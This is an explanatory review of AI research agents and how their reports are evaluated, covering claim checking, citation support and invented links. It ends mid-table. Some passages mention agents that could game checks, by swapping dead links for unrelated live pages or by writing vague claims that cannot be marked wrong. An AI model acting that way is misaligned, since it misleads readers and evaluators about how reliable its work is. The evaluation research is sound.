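# Autonomous research agents that plan and write their own reports: reliability, calibration and how to measure them

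## What research agents do and how their reports can fail

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans an investigation, carries it out with tools such as a search engine or a programming environment, and writes a report on the findings. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce text. The surrounding software turns some of the model's output into actions, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the process. A source-based agent searches for documents, reads them and writes a synthesis with citations. Companies usually sell this kind of agent as "deep research". An experiment-running agent writes code, runs experiments with it and presents the results as a scientific paper.

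Both kinds arrived within half a year of each other. In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that went from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper for less than $15 per paper. Google added a Deep Research feature to its Gemini assistant that December. OpenAI released ChatGPT's version on 2 February 2025 and said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it worked for 5 to 30 minutes on a request that might take a person many hours.

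By late 2026, several established makers and a growing number of challengers offer source-based research agents. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) compares the team's own agent with those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three papers by a later version of the AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments, to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but changed nothing in the papers. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

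Someone who does a literature search personally learns which sources were thin and which leads went nowhere, while someone who receives an agent's report gets only the finished prose. The more people act on such reports without seeing the work, the more it matters that the reports are right. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave one indication of how much work is now delegated to AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though no measured part ran fully autonomously (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. The estimate also relied on AI. Anthropic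 drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude investigate how each type of task was done, and had a separate Claude grader assign the level of automation (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

### From a question to a cited report

Suppose a clinic manager asks a source-based agent whether tarovine, an imaginary drug, prevents migraine. The agent searches in many steps, and each step depends on what the last one turned up. Retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique, would instead fetch the passages most similar to the question and answer from those. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces what such an agent can do to three actions: search the web, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts; fetch the full content of a page; and stop.

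Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how a commercial product did this in mid-2025. A lead agent plans an approach to the tarovine question and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and would otherwise lose the plan during a long run. The lead agent then creates subagents, perhaps one for clinical trials, one for side effects and one for treatment guidelines, and gives each an objective and boundaries. Anthropic's instructions scale the effort to the question, from one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for a complex investigation.

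Each subagent starts with short, broad queries and narrows them. It opens pages, assesses their content, looks for gaps and writes the next query accordingly. It then passes back condensed findings, so the lead agent mostly works from notes on the sources. If the notes leave a gap, such as no trial lasting longer than six months, the lead agent can send out more subagents. Once it has enough information, it writes the report, and a separate citation agent reads the report and the documents and matches each claim to a passage in a source.

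Other systems arrange the same loop differently, which affects what can go wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent in which a planner divides the topic into sections and a researcher module cycles through thinking, searching and reading. A reflection step repeats the cycle if the evidence has gaps or inconsistencies. A writer module then composes the introduction and conclusion from the accumulated research. The Meituan LongCat Team's system puts more work into the plan. Several planners search briefly before proposing one, and a critic looks for missing questions before the plan is fixed. Each researcher then writes its own section, including citations, from the evidence it has just read, and editors revise the assembled draft using only facts and citations already in it. Citing evidence just after reading it should make stray citations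 less likely than adding them at the end. However, a question missing from the plan is unlikely to be added later unless a section researcher happens upon it.

Yu and colleagues catalogued agents' errors by examining complete logs of their runs. An agent may rely on the search engine's extracts without opening the pages themselves. It may retrieve the relevant fact but fail to use it, or stop before it has the evidence it needs. When sources conflict, it may go with the one it found first, and when it runs out of evidence, it may fill the gap with what the model learned from its training text. Over a long run it may drift away from the request. Dead links and websites that block automated visitors can also keep it from reading a source. The finished report may show no sign of these problems, so the clinic manager cannot tell whether a trial never took place or the agent failed to open the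 page describing it.

### From an idea to a paper

An agent that runs experiments has to produce its evidence as well as describe it. The 2024 AI Scientist started from a small working program, for instance one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. It proposed research ideas, scored them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to discard any that were too similar to existing work. A coding assistant then planned a series of experiments and changed the program to run them. If a run crashed, the assistant received the error message and could try again up to four times. After each experiment, it wrote notes in the style of a lab journal and revised the plan, for up to five rounds. It also made the figures and wrote a note describing each one.

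The system wrote the paper section by section from those notes and figures. Lu and colleagues instructed it to use only real experimental results and real citations. It then had 20 rounds of literature search to find papers to cite, followed by another pass to remove repetition. Finally, an automated reviewer assessed the paper.

The later version can write its own starting program and explores many variants of an experiment in a branching search. It runs a first investigation, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes components one at a time to see which matter. The best-performing variant at each stage becomes the starting point for the next. This is a sensible way to find something that works, but when runs are noisy, the best of many tends to look better than it really is because of luck.

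Even when an agent is instructed to use real results, those results may not mean what the paper claims. Yamada and colleagues list common failures, including programs that implement the main idea incorrectly, errors in the experiments and inaccurate citations. A reader can compare a source-based report with the pages it cites, but a number from an experiment may exist only in the files of one run. Checking that number depends on provenance, the record of which source, run or file a reported statement or number came from.

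### One sentence, six questions

Suppose the report on tarovine says, "Across four randomised trials, tarovine reduced monthly migraine days by 30% compared with placebo (Meyer 2024)." The drug, the trials and the Meyer citation are all invented for this example. A source-based agent would have taken the 30% figure from something it read, while an experiment-running agent might have computed it by pooling the trial data with its own code.

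The sentence contains several claims. A claim is a statement small enough to check on its own: that there were four trials, that they were randomised, that migraine days fell, that the drop was 30%. One of these can be wrong while the others are correct.

Suppose a report makes a claim about a drug, gives a figure of 30%, and cites a paper by Meyer. Whether the claim is true depends on the drug and the patients, not on the report. The claim is supported if the content of the cited paper backs it. If Meyer's paper deals only with dosage, the claim is unsupported, even if 30% is correct. If the paper gives 30% only because Meyer made an arithmetical error, the claim is supported but false. A checker who finds the figure in the paper therefore still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

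A true and well-supported sentence can still mislead if the report leaves out important facts. For example, a report may cite four trials that found a benefit from a drug but omit a fifth, larger than the other four combined, that found none. Or it may omit that a quarter of the patients stopped taking the drug because of nausea. Checking the sentence itself would not reveal these omissions, so a checker needs some independent idea of what a good answer would contain.

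The sentence may not match the work the agent did. "Across four randomised trials" suggests that someone examined four trials, but the agent may have read only one abstract. If it pooled the data itself, its code may have skipped a trial because of a badly formatted file, and the paper may still give the number as four. In either case, the 30% figure might still be correct by luck. Yu and colleagues warn against judging agents by their final answers alone, because an invalid process can still produce a correct response.

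A finding may not recur, either because the agent works differently the next time or because the original result arose by chance. Anthropic notes that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so a second request might return a different set of trials and a different percentage. To see how chance can produce a finding, suppose tarovine has no effect and an agent tests it against twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance threshold. On average, one outcome will look like a benefit, and if the agent writes up only that one, the report will contain a false finding.

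Finally, the sentence may be more confident than its evidence allows. It has no hedge such as "may" or "preliminary evidence suggests", so a reader will take it as settled. Four large, consistent trials could justify that tone, but four small trials that disagree could not, even if the 30% figure later proves right. When OpenAI launched deep research, it conceded that the tool often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

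### Reliability, calibration and how people grade reports

Reliability is how regularly an agent's reports meet five conditions: their claims are true, their sources support those claims, they leave out nothing that matters, they describe the work as it happened, and their findings appear again when someone repeats the investigation. Because reliability is a property of the agent over many reports, one good report on tarovine is little evidence of it.

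An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims, about eighty of them should be true. If only fifty are true, it is overconfident. Calibration is different from reliability. An agent that is wrong four times in ten can be perfectly calibrated if it attaches 60% confidence to its claims, and its readers then know how far to trust them. An agent that is nearly always right but qualifies every sentence is underconfident, and so badly calibrated despite being reliable.

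Yuan and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with a model that names Yuri Gagarin, without hedging, as the first person on the Moon. That answer is easy to check, but an open-ended report has no answer key, which is the main obstacle to measuring its calibration. To address this, their agent breaks the report into smaller questions and gives each a confidence score. They say the score reflects how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion, and does not directly estimate the chance that the answer is correct. A conclusion affected by Meyer's arithmetical error could therefore still score highly.

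Checking reports by hand is slow, so developers commonly use a judge, a language model that grades a report or checks a claim. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria. For the tarovine question, a rubric might require the report to mention side effects and give the length of the trials. Anthropic used a single judge with criteria for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. The judge tested factual accuracy by checking whether claims matched the sources, which is a test of support as defined above. An agent that accurately copied a false statement from a source could therefore pass. The automated grading also missed a problem that human testers noticed, which was that early versions of the agent tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative academic documents.

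A judge can also grade only what it receives. The automated reviewer in the 2024 AI Scientist scored the soundness, presentation and contribution of each finished paper from its text. It did not see the code or logs, so it could not check whether the experiments matched their descriptions.

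## Whether the claims are true

Some claims in a report are easy to check because the right answer is on a public page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional financial research, describes one agent's investment report that said Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page that the report cited gives the date as 3 November. The paper also describes a report that correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that the evaluators could not find, even in a web archive.

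A whole report has no answer key, so evaluators split it into claims, look for evidence on each one without relying on the report's own citations, and label each claim.

### Splitting a report and checking the pieces

Checking a text claim by claim is older than research agents. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into claims and looks them up in a knowledge source. Evaluators typically apply it to narrow tasks such as biographies, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). In SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, a language model runs several Google searches for each claim and judges it from the short extracts in the results.

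In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) split a text into sentences and the sentences into facts. They then rewrote each fact so that it made sense alone. For example, "It reduced them by 30%" would become "tarovine reduced monthly migraine days by 30% compared with placebo". Finally, they dropped irrelevant or repetitive facts. Two doctors reviewed 469 of the resulting facts and found 96.4% faithful to the original.

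A report's accuracy score depends on the size of the units an evaluator checks. If a sentence makes four claims and one is false, an evaluator who counts claims records 75% accuracy, while one who counts sentences, and fails any sentence with a false claim, records zero. Accuracy figures from two studies are comparable only if both use the same unit.

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial systems, nearly all from August and September 2025. Its checking agent picked out statements about numbers, dates, events and the like, searched the web, and marked each statement right, wrong or unknown. The average number of wrong statements per report ranged from 1.8 for DeepSeek to 9.1 for Perplexity, but counting errors favours short reports. DeepSeek's reports had about 25 checkable statements each, so roughly 7% were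 wrong. Gemini's had 4.2 errors each, but among 87 checkable statements, so about 5% were wrong.

Every system produced more unknown statements than wrong ones, and an unknown statement may be true but obscure. When four experts labelled 80 statements, they agreed with the checking agent on 73%, with "unknown" counted as a failure. A reviewer then examined 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them, but had help from another language model, so this is weak evidence that the agent was the better judge.

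Researchers can check answers to medical questions against the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which publishes peer-reviewed syntheses of the studies on a clinical question, each with a short conclusion by experts. Jung and colleagues put 268 questions from recent reviews to eight models and agents, both with and without filters that kept the review out of the search results. Across the systems, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Some reversed the effect of a treatment, and others overstated the certainty of the evidence. The researchers read 20 logs closely and found errors in how the agent combined the evidence in 18 of them, but errors in how it found or chose sources in only six.

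Those percentages are quite noisy. Two doctors labelling the same facts for correctness agreed on only 69% of them, and the judge model agreed with each doctor about as often. An answer can contain dozens of facts, and a single fact wrongly judged "contradicted" counts against the whole answer, so some of the failing answers may contain no real contradiction.

Newer models do better, but still make many mistakes. With the filters on, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 out of 1 on Jung and colleagues' combined measure of correctness and coverage, compared with 0.337 for the best of the original eight systems. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) checked claims by six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic that an existing paper nearly answers a research question. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which Zyskind hid from the search. Of 43 such claims, 34 were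 wrong, partly because few existing papers come close to answering new questions. When Zyskind asked the models to check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34, so they could recognise most of the errors they had made while writing the answer.

### Labels that can be challenged

These tests treat expert judgement as the standard. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (March 2026) tested the experts themselves. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, and asked each to write questions on topics where they had published. Research agents answered the questions, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

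The researchers hid 143 claims whose correct labels they already knew among the rest. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims they had confirmed against a source. Working without an AI's verdicts, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%, so the experts must have missed many of the planted errors.

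Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure that treats every label as provisional:

1. A checking agent (the "challenger") labels all the claims and gives reasons.
2. Where its label differs from the current one, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor, here the expert, compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label only if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The new label and its reasons enter the next version of the benchmark, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

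The experts went through three rounds of this, each with a stronger challenger. They did not know how good the challengers were.

| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The experts weighed the agent's verdicts rather than simply deferring to them. In the first audit round, they corrected their labels on 32 of the hidden claims after seeing a correct verdict from the agent, kept the right label on 19 when the agent was wrong, and were misled by it on four. They were much better at weighing two arguments than at finding all the evidence themselves. The three audit rounds took about a third of the total expert time.

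DeepFact-Eval, the challenger in the last two rounds, is the team's own checking agent. It reads the whole report for context, searches broadly and summarises the documents it finds. It then looks in each document for answers to detailed follow-up questions. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, it labelled 83.4% of the benchmark's claims correctly, compared with 55.9% for SAFE and 69.1% for GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team repurposed as a checker.

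Of the two older tools, SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because it reads only search extracts and a claim in a technical report rarely has one sentence that confirms it. GPT-Researcher recognised 99% of them but also accepted many unsupported claims, often because a source was on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval is thorough but costs $1.16 per claim, or about $160 for a report with 140 claims.

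The comparison may make DeepFact-Eval look better than it is, because experts read its arguments before settling the labels used to score it. The hidden claims don't have this problem because their labels were fixed in advance, but they make up less than a quarter of the test. The benchmark also doesn't estimate how often reports are wrong. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of its claims were unsupported, but the researchers deliberately favoured claims that were important or that an automatic checker had flagged.

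### Where false claims start and how they spread

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced DeepHalluBench, which examines an agent's whole run because a label on the finished report does not show when the agent went wrong. It tests six agents, from Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce, on 100 tasks. The researchers reconstructed each run from what the product displayed and divided it into repeated cycles of planning, searching and summarising.

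One scheme for classifying errors defines a planning error as a step that misreads the request or a condition that the agent never addresses. A badly worded search query also counts as a planning error. Poor search results do not count against the agent, because the search engine is outside it, but neglecting useful results does. A summarising error is a claim that the retrieved documents do not support, or that the agent credits to the wrong document. The final report counts as the last summary. Because the scheme tests claims against what the agent retrieved, a true claim from the model's memory can still count as a fabrication.

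An error spreads when a later step is reasonable in itself but relies on an earlier fabrication. Suppose the agent looking into tarovine writes in its notes, without any evidence, that the drug is approved only for adults. It then searches only for trials in adults, which is sensible given the notes, and the report leaves out teenagers.

Between 9.8% and 15.1% of the agents' claims were fabrications in this sense. A much smaller share of planned steps, at most 1.8%, relied on an earlier fabrication. The researchers also linked errors that appeared to follow from one another into chains. In Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. This is partly expected, because an early error has more later steps to affect. But the agents also made less use of documents they found later, even when those were more relevant, which would make an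 early mistake harder to correct.

None of these rates describes everyday use. Zhan and colleagues ran two other agents on several hundred candidate tasks and kept the 75 that produced the most hallucination. They then added 25 questions altered to have no answer. Gemini recognised none of these as unanswerable. The Salesforce agent recognised 80% of them, but got none of the 25 answerable short questions right. A stress test like this can reveal weaknesses and show how they arise, but a clinic manager cannot use it to estimate how many errors to expect in an ordinary report, because the researchers chose tasks that produced many errors.

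*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with several agents. It compares each agent's output with that agent's input and traces faults in the final report to the agent that introduced them. It measures whether citations support the claims, not whether the claims are true. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agents that write research notes made a mistake in 71% of sampled sentences, against 31% for the lead agent. Yet 84.7% of the faults in the final reports began with the lead agent, which writes the reports. Most were citation faults, and about three in ten were hallucinations. Some errors from earlier agents did reach the final report, as when a search agent invented a claim and the other agents passed it on unchanged.

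These results are compatible with Zhan and colleagues' finding about early errors. Zhan and colleagues counted the errors that caused other errors, while Hirsch and colleagues counted faults in the finished text. Checking the notes would catch different mistakes from checking the final draft.

The October 2026 error analysis by Yu and colleagues, which covered 100 reports from each of two open frameworks, shows how much the kind of failure varies between systems. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, produced 44 reports with none of the three types of error they looked for. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, produced 13. Open Deep Research's most common error was straying from the request, which it did in 51 reports, and it included invented material in 25. Step Deep Research strayed from the request in only seven reports but included invented material in 80. It also ignored conflicts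 between sources or relied too heavily on one source in 23 reports.

The frameworks ran on different models, so the comparison cannot show whether the framework or the model made the difference. GPT-5 was also the judge, so in one case it graded its own reports.

The same study found that agents recover from many errors. On one set of search tasks, only 28% of an agent's steps were free of technical faults such as using the wrong tool, but it answered 63% of the questions correctly. A failed search often returns an error message or an empty page, which gives the agent a reason to try again, whereas a fabricated claim in its notes looks like any other claim.

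### The chance that nothing is false

Even a very low error rate leaves few long reports free of errors. Suppose a report makes 140 independent claims, and each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 140 times:

0.99^140 ≈ 0.24

The report contains 1.4 false claims on average and has about a 24% chance of containing none. To raise that chance to 90%, the agent could make only about one false claim in every 1,300.

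Real claims are not independent, since several may come from the same source or follow from the same misreading. Huang and colleagues account for this in their statistics by treating the report, not the claim, as the independent unit. Dependence between claims usually raises the chance that a report has no errors. Suppose the 140 claims form 14 groups of ten, and each group is either entirely true or entirely false. If each group has the same 99% chance of being true, the chance that all the claims are true is 0.99^14, or about 87%.

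The average number of false claims per report is still 1.4, but they are now concentrated in fewer reports. A report with any false claims has about 11 of them on average, compared with about two when claims are independent. Assuming independence, as the 24% figure does, therefore probably underestimates both how many reports have no false claims and how many false claims the others contain. Links between claims could in principle have the reverse effect, if one false claim made the rest more likely to be true, but a shared source or mistake makes the rest more likely to be false.

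The same arithmetic limits how much an automatic checker can help with a good report. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 8% of the supported claims in its benchmark. At that rate, it would flag about 11 true claims in the 140-claim report, along with the one or two false ones if it caught them. Ordinary claims are probably easier than the ones in the benchmark, so the real number may be lower, but someone would still have to check every flag.

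### Claims that are hard to label

Some claims become false after the agent writes them. "Tarovine has no approved competitor" might be true in March but not in June. It is fair to judge the agent by the facts on the date of the report, but someone who reads the claim in June will still be misinformed unless it includes a date.

New research can make a label outdated even when the underlying facts have not changed. SciFact, an older set of scientific claims with expert labels, includes the claim that drugs for attention deficit disorder do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and labels it true. DeepFact-Eval rejected it. Huang and colleagues found that the label reflected the evidence at the time, but later research had followed patients for longer and found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Versioned labels with written reasons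 make such a change visible, whereas a fixed answer key would count the checker as wrong.

Huang and colleagues label a claim contradictory if a reliable source refutes it and no equally strong source supports it, and inconclusive if the evidence conflicts and nothing resolves the conflict. They score both as "unsupported", so an unqualified answer to an open question fails even if it later proves right. "Trials disagree about whether tarovine works" is a separate claim, which can be true while the dispute continues.

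A checker must also separate what a report asserts from what it mentions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave agents files containing fabricated findings and asked a judge whether the resulting reports adopted them. A report counted as adopting a false finding only if it presented the finding as its own conclusion, not if it quoted the finding or set it against better evidence. A method that splits text carelessly could lose this distinction by turning "the company claims that tarovine cures migraine" into "tarovine cures migraine".

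No one can yet check whether a forecast is true, and Huang and colleagues exclude forecasts from the claims that they label. Part of a forecast may still be checkable, such as whether an agency did predict that sales would double by 2030. The prediction itself cannot be checked until 2030, and even then one outcome is little evidence of whether the agent's confidence was reasonable.

Finally, some claims are too vague to be marked true or false. Factcheck-Bench, another older dataset, marks "China's Olympic success has been remarkable since 1980s" as false. DeepFact-Eval marked it true, and a human reviewer judged it unverifiable because "remarkable" is a matter of opinion. Other claims are vague about their subject. The same dataset includes the claim that Lawson "was first established in 1975". This is true of the Japanese company but not of the brand, which began with an American dairy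 store in 1939.

Leaving vague claims out of the score is reasonable, but it lets agents raise their scores by being vague. An agent that replaced claims like "tarovine reduced migraine days by 30%" with "tarovine shows promise" would look more accurate, because the vague version can't be marked wrong, but its reports would be less useful. Evaluations therefore need to give the number of checkable claims per report alongside the accuracy rate.

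## Whether the cited sources support the claims

A true claim can still carry a citation that does not back it. Suppose the clinic manager wants to check that tarovine reduced migraine days by 30%, and looks up the paper by Meyer that the report cites. The check can fail in three ways:

- The source is invented. Meyer never wrote such a paper, or the web address never led anywhere.
- The source is real, but the claim has no support. Meyer studied only dosage, and none of the report's other sources gives the 30% figure either.
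- The citation is misplaced. Another source on the report's list does give the figure, but the agent cited Meyer.

A simple program can catch many invented sources by requesting each cited page. A misplaced citation only needs to be changed to the right source, but an unsupported claim has to be removed from the report or held back until there is better evidence.

Evaluators commonly score citations with two measures from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023:

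- Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they accompany.

Citation precision and recall can differ widely. When Hirsch and colleagues ran Nvidia's AI-Q on 50 questions, its precision was 87.6% and its recall was 64.5%. Most of its citations were sound, but more than a third of the claims that needed support did not have enough.

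Some researchers use the same terms differently. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) compares an agent's citations with a fixed list of papers that a human author cited on the same topic. Precision is the share of the agent's sources that appear on the list, so it measures whether the agent found the expected papers, not whether those papers support its claims.

### Invented sources

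Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected about 23,000 links from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. A program requested each page and, if it did not open, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They classed a dead link as stale if it had a saved copy, because the page had once existed, and as invented if it did not. Links to sites that refuse automated visitors did not count as dead.

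| System | Links tested | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Four GPT models with search | 296 to 402 each | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 models with search | 1,609 and 2,433 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% |
| Two Claude models with search | 641 and 1,735 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% |

At these rates, about 15 of the 113 links in an average Gemini report were invented, compared with one or two of the 41 links in an average OpenAI report.

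Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that only run a search before answering. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight search models did.

The four GPT models had no stale links. Real search results include some pages that have since disappeared, so the absence of stale links suggests that these models were composing addresses rather than copying them from results. The researchers could not see inside the products to confirm this.

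The reported rates of invented references can be too high, so calling them conservative lower bounds, as the paper does, is too generous. The archive is incomplete, and the method counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. The method also misses an invented reference if its address opens an unrelated page, which lowers the rate.

In a larger test, three search models answered questions from experts in 32 fields, and about 8% of their 168,000 links were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of dead links ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

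Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a small program called urlhealth, which runs the check described above, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

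The exact figures after correction are doubtful. The paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were invented, which cannot be right if only 0.6% were dead, since every invented link is dead. The tool, urlhealth, also could not classify between 10% and 20% of the links, although most of a sample of these opened in an ordinary browser. More fundamentally, urlhealth tests only whether a page exists, so an agent could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page unrelated to the claim.

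### Real sources and unsupported claims

Links from more recent models nearly always work, but the linked pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was on the topic of the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of claims supported by the pages was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages will therefore overestimate how well the sources support the report.

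The true rates of support may be somewhat higher, because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the agent had not meant it to cover. A language model judged whether the sources supported the claims. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions but do not say how often they agreed with them.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much an agent could search by capping its tool calls. When the cap rose from two calls to 150, the share of cited claims that had support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The team's explanation is that an agent with more material is more likely to confuse which information came from which source. The decline is plausible and appears in both models, but the samples may be small. Claude's results at 50 calls, for example, are consistent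 with a sample of as few as 49 citations.

Giving a model more of each source seems to increase the share of its cited claims that the sources support. Chaganti had a small model that runs on a laptop write cited answers to 63 research questions. When the model received 1,500 characters per source instead of 400, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%. When Chaganti gave it the papers that human authors had cited, the same increase in text raised the share from 37% to 58%, so having the right papers did not make the model describe them more faithfully. An automatic classifier judged whether claims were supported, and a second one from a different family also found the gain.

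Partial support is common and hard to score. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical questions to three open models and checked 4,649 of their citations, all to papers and trials that exist. One judge model rated 37% of the citations as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as not supporting it. Another judge rated 11% as not supporting it. By the first judge's ratings, counting partial support as success would raise the success rate from 37% to 84%. Wrong citations were no more likely in answers that were poorly grounded overall, so a well-grounded answer gave no assurance that any particular citation was right.

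How agents pass information along also affects whether the cited sources support the claims. On 20 questions, Hirsch and colleagues found a citation recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, all open-source multi-agent systems. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a document, so readers could not check the source. TrajectoryKit repeatedly made up a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

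Two small changes to AI-Q each seemed to raise recall, from 64.5% to about 70%, without lowering the reports' usual quality score. One change gave the agent that writes the report extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes on them. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points each, so the gains are uncertain.

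Recent models still overstate what their sources contain. Zyskind found that late-2026 systems often wrongly claim that an existing paper nearly answers a new research question. Zyskind then repeated the test without live search, giving all six systems the same papers. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper nearly answered the question. Better searching would not have prevented these errors, because the systems already had the papers. When asked to check the claims separately, the systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept nine of the 12 correct ones.

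### DeepTRACE and its two matrices

Checking a claim only against the source it cites can't show whether the claim is unsupported or the citation is misplaced. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, ICLR 2026) therefore compares every statement in a report with every source the report lists.

A language model splits the report into statements and sets aside those that do not help answer the question, such as introductory remarks. A program downloads the text of the sources. The method then builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix, C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites that source and 0 otherwise. In the support matrix, S, a cell is 1 if a judge model finds that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it.

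Three measures follow. The sums run over all cells, and multiplying C by S cell by cell leaves a 1 only where a citation and real support coincide:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

unsupported statements = relevant statements whose row in S is all zeros / relevant statements

The paper's own example has seven statements, six of them relevant, and five sources.

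| Statement | Source cited | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Neither does |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No |
| 7 | None | |

Four of the seven citations are correct, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix contains ten 1s, and the report cites four of those pairs, so citation thoroughness is 4/10. Only statement 3 has no supporting source on the list, so the unsupported rate is 1/6.

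Statements 3 and 6 both lower citation accuracy. No listed source supports statement 3. Statement 6 cites the wrong source, but another on the list supports it, so an editor could correct the citation without changing the sentence.

Thoroughness is the hardest of the three to interpret. If ten sources all report that tarovine reduces migraine days, an agent that cites only the best one scores 1/10 for that statement. Most readers would prefer that single citation to ten, so a low score is not necessarily a fault.

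### What the audit found in August 2025

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI products through their ordinary web pages. Of the questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The team counts nine systems, though the results cover eleven products or modes. These describe the products as they were on 27 August 2025, and all have changed since. The table gives results for the deep research modes, in per cent.

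| Mode | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | One-sided answers | "Overconfident" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 54.7 | 15.2 |
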